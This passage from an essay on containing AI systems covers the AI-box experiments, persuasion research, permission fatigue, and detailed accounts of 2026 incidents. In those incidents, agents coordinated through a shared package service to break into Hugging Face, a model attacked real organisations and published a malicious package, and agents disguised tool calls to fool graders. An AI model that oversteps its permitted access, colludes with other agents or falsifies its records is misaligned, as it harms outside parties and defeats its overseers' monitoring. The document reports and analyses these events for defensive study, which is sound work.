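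When staff shared the successful prompt in the company's chat system, someone pointed out that other internal agents read those messages. The staff added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. An instruction saved in an agent's notes can be worse, since the agent may read it again at the start of every session.

One partial defence is to have a separate agent read untrusted material and pass on only structured facts, such as a date and a price. This limits what gets in, much as an oracle's list limits what gets out. It fails if the main agent trusts those facts more than it would have trusted the document, because an attacker who fools the reading agent can then send instructions that carry the company's own authority.

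## The people and companies that guard the boundary

A person who can approve an agent's request, or let it out entirely, is part of the containment and can fail like any other part. An AI might persuade that person, or might not need to if the person has stopped reading the requests.

### The AI-box experiments

The AI-box experiments began as a way to settle an argument. As Yudkowsky tells it, one person proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other replies that an AI smarter than people would convince them. The first can't imagine any words that would do this, since a guard can always say no. Yudkowsky offered to test this by playing the AI in a private text chat. The other player, the "gatekeeper", had to talk to him for at least two hours but could resolve in advance to refuse. If the gatekeeper hadn't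 released him by the end, Yudkowsky would pay $10.

Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell on those terms in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July, and both let him out. A footnote on the If Anyone Builds It website describes a game in which the guard staked $20 and Yudkowsky staked nothing. If that is the McFadzean game, the footnote reverses who stood to pay.

Yudkowsky wrote most of the rules after those two games. The person playing the AI can't offer real money or make real threats, and the guard has to release the AI deliberately. Accepting a blueprint for a dangerous machine doesn't count, although a real AI could escape that way. The guard can drop out of character, refuse to listen to reason, or resist in any other way except by staying silent.

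Other rules help the AI. Its player decides the result of any test inside the game, so if the guard demands a cure for cancer, the player can declare that the AI's cure works. The guard has sole authority over the box and can't consult anybody.

Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted to prevent people from reading what had worked on somebody else and deciding that it wouldn't have worked on them. He later played three more games after people offered him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped with three wins in five games.

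Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games. According to the Alignment Forum entry, his games had no time limit and he approached the guards himself, whereas Yudkowsky's guards had come to him. The entry reports that both men won many games but not all, and it gives no score for Corwin.

Later players had mixed results too. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes two games that Tuxedage won in 2013, one as the guard and one as the AI, so only one win was an escape. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, has a list of writing on AI boxing that includes other posts by Tuxedage, whose titles record a loss that January and two more in late September. The list also includes a guard's victory from 2022 and a log of a game from 2012, so not every transcript is secret. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, another guard admits giving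 in.

Some people who were sure they would refuse have released an "AI" that was only another person typing, which is good evidence against the claim that started these games. But the games are poor evidence of how often this would happen. Even if Yudkowsky's five guards had been a random sample, his three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. They weren't a random sample, because his stated policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and couldn't imagine being persuaded. That may have selected for stubborn people, but also for people who enjoy long arguments about AI.

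Because of the secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether Yudkowsky's arguments would have worked on a real guard. A player might let the AI win so that the public takes the danger seriously, but that wouldn't be a reason to open a real box. Yudkowsky denies using any trick. One of the guards who released him has said that he still supports boxing where it makes sense.

The stakes were also unrealistic. Real guards would risk far more than $20, but a real AI could offer them cures that worked outside the game, and it might be much better at persuasion than any human player. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

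A low success rate could still be a serious problem. If an AI had a 1% chance of talking its way out in each of 100 independent conversations, it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Debate champions and canvassers

Much better measurements of AI persuasion now exist, but the participants weren't guarding a contained AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI arguing for it, without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more.

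The shift in the table is the difference between each group's ratings and those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
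| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 43 | 16 hours of paid research, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | Instructions to supply information | About 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, and the best debaters could win £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved so little afterwards that it could have been due to chance. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

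The AI's lead seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiments, groups that made more claims were more persuasive, but no experiment varied only the number of claims, so length or speed could also explain part of the difference. Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they were told was inaccurate.

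In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

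Most of these effects wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

### From changing an opinion to breaking a rule

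None of these participants had any reason to resist. Changing their minds about a policy broke no rule, and the most they could lose was £1 they had just received. A trained guard would know that the speaker was an AI, that it might want to get out, and that releasing it could get the guard fired or do far worse harm. We can't tell from an average shift of 13 points how many people would do something they had firmly resolved not to. Hackenburg and colleagues also studied strangers who had volunteered for online surveys, and they warn that people who wouldn't choose to have such conversations may respond differently.

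Guards might get better at resisting persuasion with practice. The newsletter Import AI (2025) describes an experiment in which people paired with an AI persuader became less persuaded over time, perhaps because they had learned to recognise its style. That would favour experienced guards over newcomers, unless the AI also adapted.

The measurements apply much more directly to guards whose job is to form an opinion. Suppose a manager has to decide whether an agent is safe enough to have network access, and reads the agent's own account of its work. If the account persuades the manager, the agent gets access through the proper procedure. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this danger, that an AI with bad aims could influence the people auditing it. Auditors are also exposed to the weakness they found, because a long report full of claims may convince them whether or not the claims are true.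 It would hardly matter that the effect faded within months if the manager had already granted access that was hard to revoke.

The same experiments suggest limiting how fast and how much the AI can write to its guards as a defence. Under those limits, it would still have been as persuasive as a coached debate champion. The limits would be too restrictive for an agent's ordinary work, but a company could apply them only to messages about the agent's own permissions. The guard would then have less information for hard decisions and would need to get the rest from another source.

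### Approving without reading

An AI can get past an inattentive human guard without having to persuade them of anything. Anthropic's usage data showed that people using its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of its requests for permission. Careful users might approve just as many, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. More worryingly, users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. To find out how many dangerous requests get through, a company would have to plant some that users should refuse and count the approvals.

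Claude Code's sandbox reduced the number of permission requests by 84%. Users didn't have to become more careful, because they had far fewer decisions to make. But the remaining requests are likely to be riskier, since they are for things the sandbox doesn't allow, and users may still click "yes" out of habit.

Experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. They seem to watch for signs of trouble instead of judging each step. Anthropic doubts that this will be enough as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once. It now also offers an automatic mode in which software approves the safer actions. The software stops about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Unlike a person, it doesn't get bored, but its mistakes may be consistent enough for an agent to learn which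 actions it allows.

### More guards and fewer exceptions

If one guard is unreliable, a company could require the agreement of several. Yudkowsky suggested games with a committee of guards in 2002 but left other people to run them. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of persuading each of three guards, and their decisions are independent. If all three have to agree, its chance of release falls to 0.1%. If any one of them can open the box alone, the chance rises to about 27%. So adding guards makes the box less secure unless the lock itself requires all of them. Real guards' decisions also aren't independent, because colleagues with the same training may fall for the same argument, and the first one persuaded may help persuade the rest.

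Requiring several people to approve an action also takes time. A company can accept the delay for a rare decision, such as moving an agent to a less restricted network, but three people can't examine each of the hundreds of commands in a programming job.

Another suggestion is to separate the people who talk to the AI from the people who have the power to release it. The AI then can't directly persuade anyone who could release it, but the second group has to rely on the first group's reports, and someone the AI has convinced may write a report that persuades the second group. Supporters of containment also propose short shifts, training in recognizing manipulation, and deliberately dull output. Short shifts give the AI less time with each person, but they may also replace experienced guards with newcomers who haven't yet learned its style.

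A fixed rule removes the need for judgement. The operators might decide before a test that nobody will extend the AI's access until the test is over, whatever it offers or predicts. The guard can then refuse even without finding a flaw in the AI's argument. But the guard would also have to refuse if the AI truthfully warned of a fault that only it could repair in time. Operators have to accept this loss beforehand, because an exception for emergencies would give the AI a reason to claim that there was one.

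In the strictest design, nobody working with the agent can grant an exception. The original version of Anthropic's Cowork was sealed in this way, so its users couldn't have opened it, however persuasive the agent was. But Anthropic could, and it did so in an ordinary product update to make Cowork more reliable.

### Controls that don't work together

A company may have good guards, a good sandbox and good monitoring and still leave gaps between them. Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018), in *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, borrow the software engineering term "stovepiping" for containment mechanisms that aren't integrated, either across a system or between its layers. Each mechanism controls its own area and shares little information, which leaves uncontrolled gaps through which an AI might leak out. Pittman and colleagues compare this to antivirus software, which they describe as notoriously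 stovepiped.

The paper is a review with no experiment, and its account of how an AI would exploit the gaps, by restoring an "equilibrium" in its environment, is too vague to test. But its basic complaint is sound. Cowork later provided an example when its virtual machine shut out companies' own security software.

The advice to integrate seems to conflict with Babcock and colleagues' advice to use different kinds of barriers so that one flaw wouldn't open them all. If integration means putting the sandbox, the monitor and the approvals under a single administrator's account, anyone who stole the password could disable all three. To avoid this, the mechanisms can share what they detect but keep separate controls. A guard deciding on a request for network access should be able to see that the sandbox has blocked the same agent 40 times that day, but the guard's account shouldn't be able to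 switch the sandbox off.

### Whether companies would keep the box closed

Yudkowsky and Soares's first objection to keeping an AI in a box, on the If Anyone Builds It website, is that developers won't do it. A sealed system is useless, so every developer has to open the box somewhat, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect competition to make developers open it much further. Companies connect an AI to customers' email and the web because it earns more with that access, and a company that held back would lose its place to a more reckless one. Smaller firms then attach each new model to every tool they can find, which creates far more activity than people could monitor.

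In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have rejected outright giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. That level of access had since become routine, and its developers were more productive as a result. Anthropic reasons that risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but more capable models with more access could do more damage. Not using the agents also means giving up more and more, since they can now do work that used to take a whole team.

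That is a reasonable way for a business to think, but it can increase the risk at every step. If safeguards make a failure ten times less likely while new access makes it 100 times more damaging, the expected damage is ten times greater. A company can measure the extra productivity every week, but it may learn the true chance of a rare disaster only when one happens. It has even less reason to weigh the harm fully when most of it would fall on other people.

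The same account also shows that companies sometimes give up revenue or convenience for a tighter boundary. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the possible damage too great, though it expects models of similar ability to become suitable for wider release as defenders secure important systems. OpenAI has cut its training system off from the live internet. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the pressure to widen access is strong, but "they won't" is too simple a description of how these companies behave.

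Containment can make a product more valuable. A tight boundary lets users leave an agent to work alone, and Anthropic offers one sandboxed setup for Claude Code for this purpose. Customers are interrupted less often, and the company limits the damage the agent can do. Supporters of partial containment can fairly cite this as a restriction that preserves most of the product's value. An agent that repairs a program needs the program's files and a few approved services, and it is nearly as useful if it can't open the payroll records.

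Supporters also argue that imperfect containment gains time, but that time helps only if somebody uses it to study the AI or repair the systems it might attack. If a company treats a month without an escape as a reason to widen access, it ends up with a more exposed system and no benefit from the delay.

Companies therefore have a much stronger commercial reason to adopt some kinds of containment than others. Customers will pay for a sandbox that saves them from approving commands. They are less likely to pay for slow output, three human reviewers or an agent that can't read their email, though these restrictions are among the most important for an AI whose aims are in doubt. Some supporters of containment want governments to impose such restrictions on every developer, as they impose safety rules on nuclear power plants, so that no company loses customers by complying. This would answer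 the argument from competition only if the rules also bound the more reckless developers, including those in other countries.

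## What the breaches of 2026 showed

Any such rules would have to deal with more than one kind of failure, because AI systems got past their operators' boundaries in different ways in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke through existing barriers, Anthropic's models went through a gap that people had left by mistake, and other agents that had permission to use the internet did things there that nobody had approved. In September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, one of its agents got out again.

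### How OpenAI's agents came to share a message board

The test behind the attack on Hugging Face was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a specified flaw, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the tests without the filters that stop its products from helping with dangerous hacking.

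Much of the independent evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reconstructed the July attack from about 1,300 of the agents' own records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment.

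OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but all the sandboxes could use the package service, which fetched packages from outside. Many runs also used the same password for the service. As Wijk and colleagues point out, the service doesn't keep one user's activity separate from another's. Keeping the agents isolated from each other and from the internet therefore depended partly on a program that wasn't built for that purpose.

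The message board began in training, two months before the attack. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using internet files it couldn't open, a task OpenAI hadn't meant to make impossible. The agent tried and failed to get the files through the package service, and happened to leave a file of its own there. On 12 May another agent needed a missing file and left a note asking for it, though it thought an answer unlikely. The next day other agents found notes like this and began adding their own, which the shared password let them do without hacking anything. By 26 May, partly using information from the board, agents had found a flaw in the service that let them reach the internet.

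Training also encouraged this kind of behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a program it couldn't see, and earned a reward by getting into the place where the original was stored and copying it. OpenAI also found that, during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July attack, agents probed parts of the system they weren't supposed to touch more and more often.

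### The warnings

Staff noticed something wrong several times before anyone connected OpenAI's agents with Hugging Face.

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who dealt with the July outage still didn't know what the board meant |
| 27 June | Unusual network activity, which they traced to the tests and the board | The staff on call let the tests continue |
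| 5 July | The package service had crashed under the agents' activity, and someone had taken administrator control of it | Staff shut it down, withdrew the agents' passwords, blocked the known flaw and rebuilt it; the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of access rights connected with the package service | Staff stopped the tests and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

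Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The one in May was probably the most valuable, since it came about six weeks before the July tests. It may also have been the easiest to dismiss, because someone who thinks of each sandbox as separate and the package service as an approved destination won't see a few odd files there as an escape.

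Rebuilding the service cleared the board but did not remove what the model had learned. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up a new board on 8 July ran on a model that had been in training while the first board existed. Training can break Lampson's condition that a confined program keep no memory between runs, because it changes the model's weights. Habits from one run can then affect later runs even if staff delete every file.

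### Five days in July

When the tests resumed, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. One of them concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help on the package service. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July.

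The agents soon organised themselves. One with an unusually large budget took over the work of the agent that had started the board, and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents persuaded others with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but give everyone else information. The agents also got in each other's way. OpenAI quotes one complaining that a group had ignored its requests to pause.

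Most of the agents that used the board were stuck. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have handed in their flags and received full marks. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the check worked, and less to steal answers.

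On 10 July an agent found passwords that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. The next morning it found a first way into the company's servers, and hundreds of other agents stopped what they were doing to help. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that were active on the board while the attack was growing. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

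The attack also involved other companies' customers. The agents stored stolen material in a customer's account on a service that OpenAI doesn't name. They worked partly from an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal says the agents didn't breach its own isolation, and OpenAI agrees. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped running, probably because something outside ended them, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the rest. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were involved.

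Several of the assumptions behind containment failed at once. The agents' effects were not limited to known channels, because the package service carried messages and internet requests that nobody had planned for. The agents also acquired administrator rights, other people's passwords and the combined effort of hundreds of runs, far more than OpenAI had given any of them. They changed the code of the system meant to contain them by taking over virtual machines, the package service and, after the Hugging Face attack, a research cluster. The staff who judged the tests safe to continue misread what they saw, although no agent had tried to persuade them. It is also an open question whether so many cooperating agents still count as separate systems.

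### Agents that refused, and records that agents changed

Some agents read the board and left. In reasoning OpenAI published, one called the attack clearly unethical and another decided it should not take part in hacking infrastructure. Others stayed but objected to particular tactics. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another told it not to contact a real person that way. A few did damage to stop the group from moving private data.

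Agents that objected sometimes went ahead anyway. One agent stopped because it didn't think it had permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead, though it had no reason to think the other agent could authorise anything.

The refusals are evidence that training still restrained some of the models under poor conditions. But they do little for containment, because an agent that refuses doesn't stop the others from using what one willing agent has found. OpenAI gives no count of the refusals, but they can't have been common among agents that used the board on 11 July, since nine in ten joined the attack.

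Agents also interfered with the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the records they examined contained tool calls in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the examples the investigators noticed were small trials. The agents were trying to deceive an imagined grader, and the investigators saw no sign that the agents were trying to hide from people. Setting up the deception also required steps that appeared in the record.

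This is still a problem for anyone who plans to monitor agents by reading their tool calls. A monitor at the harness sees every call only if the agent can't replace the software that carries the calls out. Some agents here had replaced part of that software, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out having missed subtler changes.

### How much the ordinary safeguards would have changed

The agents in July ran without most of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. After the incident, the company created a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI says this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt, the standing instructions a product gives its model. In its technical report, OpenAI gives a similar result for Codex, whose instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds.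 The comparison was with the short, general instructions OpenAI uses to test research models, and the company calls the experiments preliminary.

That is a very large effect for a measure that takes so little effort. The measure works by changing what the model tries to do, so it isn't containment in the strict sense, and it depends on the model continuing to follow instructions when it is stuck. If the hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have attacked. Those seven might not have got nearly as far without the others, but a single agent found both the passwords and the first way into the servers.

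The finding also doesn't help much with tests like ExploitGym. These tests are meant to show what a model can do when little is holding it back, and a model that stays within bounds may reveal less. Containment for these tests therefore has to work without the model's cooperation.

OpenAI also has a system called auto-review, in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen. OpenAI ran it on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. Like the company's estimate for its reasoning monitor, this result comes from an incident that OpenAI already understood.

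### A barrier that wasn't there

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. The incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's report at length.

In every case Claude was told that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. It did have access, because Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other. Claude found real organisations, mistook them for part of the exercise and broke into their systems, using basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. It attacked one company because the company's name happened to match an invented one in the test.

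The most worrying incident affected people who had nothing to do with the test. After several failed attempts to open an account, Claude published a harmful package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Automatic scanners removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them, and the package sent passwords from that system to Claude.

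There was no barrier between Claude and the internet. Containment failed because the operators wrongly assumed they knew which channels were open. The only boundary was a false sentence in the prompt, which made matters worse because a model that believes everything it can reach is a simulation has less reason to hold back. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task.

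Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate may greatly understate how likely Claude is to attack a real organisation when it can, because the total may include many runs that had no internet access or no reason to look for targets.

### Permission to use the internet

An agent with approved internet access can do harm without crossing any barrier. Some of OpenAI's training runs in May had web access through a controlled service. On 13 May an agent in one of these runs was looking for a missing file, guessed it was on Hugging Face and used a stranger's exposed password to search there. On 26 May other agents used exposed passwords to create material on the site, including a small program for relaying web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence connecting these agents to the July attack.

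In its own tests, the UK AI Security Institute similarly found that agents had created fake online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). An agent that can set up a persona on a real website already has access outside its sandbox, so the limit on how it could use that access failed.

This is mainly a failure of the assumption about permissions. The operators thought they had granted a narrow ability, such as looking things up, but the software granted a wider one. Anthropic made the same mistake with its list of approved addresses for Cowork, and a stronger sandbox would not have helped. Besides approving particular actions, operators could let agents read copies of web pages on a computer that can't send anything out.

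### What the cases leave open

Most of these cases come from tests that asked models to hack things, so we can't use them to estimate how often an agent doing office work would try to get out. The July agents combined several unusual conditions: weakened safeguards, tasks with no solution, huge budgets and a way to find one another. An agent in a company could meet any of these conditions separately. Broken tasks are common, and many customers want an agent that rarely gives up.

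OpenAI's accounts of the incident don't describe agents copying any model's weights out of the company. This is weaker evidence than an outside search that found nothing would be. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether weights were copied, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach. At one stage the agents had administrator control of a research cluster and could read some of the company's cloud passwords. But they were trying to get a passing score, and copying weights wouldn't have helped. We can therefore learn little from the incident about how well the weights would be protected from an AI that was trying to take them.

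The evidence also has limits. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to hand most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that took some time to catch. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The investigators found no case of it lying to them but weren't confident they would have noticed. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, says in the interview with the Harvard Gazette that the public can't fully check the companies' explanations, though he finds them plausible and commends the companies for publishing.

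Even with these caveats, the cases are good evidence that current systems can break out. Agents did so to pass a test, which counts against the view that escape requires an AI far beyond human ability or one with a plan to take over.

### Poor engineering, or something harder

Many security specialists weren't impressed by the escape. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, believed a freely available model from 2025 could do the same in most networks with the right harness. He thought the story was surprising only to people who had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, argues that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. Coder has a commercial interest in sandboxes, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

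A lot supports this reading. OpenAI gave many runs the same password to one shared service, which was connected to the internet. If each run had had its own copy of the packages it was likely to need, on a machine with no outside connection, the agents would have had no board and no way to reach Hugging Face. Both are ordinary measures. An air gap wouldn't work for some of OpenAI's research tasks, which need the web, but ExploitGym agents were never supposed to have web access.

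The TechRadar article also describes a proposed scale for rating sandboxes. A score of 0 means nothing enforces the boundary, and 1 means the program inside can ignore it. Higher scores go to limits that the program can't get around and nobody can undo. By that standard, telling Claude that it had no internet access scores 0. A scale like this would help buyers compare products, but even if a thousand sandboxes each scored well, that would be little evidence that a service they all share is secure.

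If Ptacek is right that the problem was only poor engineering, nearly everyone else who uses agents probably has the same problem. OpenAI has more money and expertise than nearly any other organisation that runs agents, and it had tested this sandbox beforehand. Most companies' networks are probably less secure, and anyone can download a model from 2025.

Ordinary good practice may not be enough either. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) says flatly that this approach won't work. He quotes a post from the security company Trail of Bits, whose author expected GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape a standard virtual machine but was still struck by how often it escaped and by its methods. The post attributes the escapes to the amount of software the agent can attack, which even a harmless-looking feature such as a display increases. That is a reason to build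 much smaller virtual machines, like the microVMs Bhardwaj favours, rather than to give up on virtual machines.

#### What a better sandbox doesn't reach

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes as an outsider who is mostly trying to assess other people's arguments. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, criticises OpenAI for doing nothing about the message board in May, for a hurried repair in July, and for leaving a publicly known flaw in its Linux systems unfixed for weeks. He therefore agrees with much of the first reading.

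Green also worries about worms, programs that spread by copying themselves from one computer to the next, which better sandboxes would not obviously stop. In a passage that Willison reproduces, Green observes that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. He thinks a worm would have what it needs if the agents were people's personal assistants instead of isolated test agents, and the instructions travelled through email or shared documents instead of the package service. OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on self-copying instructions in this way, though Green says nobody has yet seen it happen outside a test.

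The agents in Green's example don't have to break anything. Each one receives a message by a permitted route, acts on it, and sends it on by another permitted route. OpenAI could have removed the July board by giving each run its own package service, because the agents didn't need to share one. A company can't give each assistant its own private email system, because the assistants need to reach other people to do their work.

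Security researchers have found a related weakness in ordinary products. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can't override* mentions seven cases involving popular programming tools, in which trusted software outside a sandbox acted on a restricted agent's output. The article concludes that the boundary has to include every system that receives, trusts or acts on that output, which is close to Lampson's transitivity rule. In October, researchers at Parameter Labs reported another example in ChatGPT, where a page meant to be isolated could get the trusted code around it to expose a user's private data. OpenAI has fixed that flaw.

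#### Where the investigators stand

METR and Redwood's investigators have not taken a position on the engineering explanation, because the scope they agreed with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards or its planned repairs. Some of their findings support that explanation, since the agents noticed one another because of the shared service, and the unsolvable tasks gave them a reason to look.

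A badly built sandbox explains how the agents could get out, but not why hundreds of them wanted to. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined anyway because they thought it would be useful to the others and were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI attributes this partly to training that had rewarded models for getting around obstacles and taught them to cooperate with other agents.

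The engineering reading seems right about July. An air gap and separate package services would probably have protected Hugging Face, and they cost far less than what followed. The reading is less convincing as a general answer, because the virtual machines around the sandboxes also failed, and agents found another route within days each time OpenAI closed one. Engineers can simplify a test laboratory until there is very little left to attack, but they can't do that for an assistant whose users want it connected to everything. The agent's own willingness to stop matters much more in that case.

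### What changed afterwards

OpenAI has adopted stronger virtual machines and network controls since July, and it has removed the package service from its research sandboxes. Among other changes made in response to the missed warnings, it now requires a monitor to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model is trained or tested with tools. For its newer Astra models, the rule covers every use with tools.

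Staff are also now expected to pause the activity that set off a most severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Those on call on 27 June didn't need a reason to let a test continue. OpenAI is also working on ways to end tests automatically if nobody responds, and on decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. It has begun training models to say that a task is broken, or to stop, when they can't complete it properly.

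These are sensible responses, but the rule about pausing depends on staff being willing to stop expensive work when the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI did show that it would accept large costs when it paused some training of its latest models and delayed its largest planned run while it repaired its systems.

An early test of the new arrangements went badly. In late September OpenAI announced that it was pausing further training of its latest internal model because an agent had reached a chatbot outside the company. According to Green, the agent had used a basic network service meant for something else. The assumption about known channels had failed again, about a month after the company published its plans for stricter isolation. This time staff caught the agent and stopped the training, a much better response than in May. OpenAI's own isolation tests, which it reported in October, went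 better.

Controls on other companies' agents have also had mixed results. In August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code's automatic approval mode that he says works 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed that a harmful program was running and tried to stop it, but the approval software, which had allowed the program to start, blocked the attempt. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access, keeping passwords away from them and monitoring what they do. Willison agrees, and in November he helped release three sandbox servers that let people run an agent's code separately from the agent. Users can change the list of approved addresses while the agent is working.

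## Proofs that a superintelligence cannot be contained

The repairs described so far assume that a good enough box would contain the AI. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle because of the limits of computing itself. The Max Planck Society gave its press release an even broader title, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The paper's central proof is short and correct, but it covers much less than either title suggests.

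### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that prints a word and stops, and others run forever, such as one that counts upwards from 1 with no instruction to stop. It isn't always easy to tell which kind a program is. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops when it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It gets past 4 (2 + 2), 6 (3 + 3) and 8 (3 + 5). Mathematicians have suspected since 1742 that the program will never find such a number, but nobody has proved it, so nobody knows whether it would ever stop. Running it may not help, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day.

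The halting problem asks for a single method that gives the right answer for every program and every input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no such method exists. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose somebody has written a program, Halts(P, x), that always answers correctly whether program P will stop when given input x.
2. Use it to write another program, Contrary. When Contrary receives the code of a program P, it asks Halts what P would do with its own code as input. If the answer is "stop", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "run forever", Contrary stops.
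3. Now give Contrary its own code. If Halts predicts that Contrary will stop, it runs forever, and if Halts predicts that it will run forever, it stops.

Whichever answer Halts gives about Contrary is wrong, so a program like Halts cannot exist. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare this to a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel. An author looks up their own book and does the opposite of what the catalogue says, which makes the catalogue wrong.

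Problems like this, which no program can solve in every case, are called undecidable. People can still tell whether many particular programs will stop.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues consider a machine that runs a program, R, on the state of the world, D, and acts on the world according to the output. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans and lets it act otherwise.

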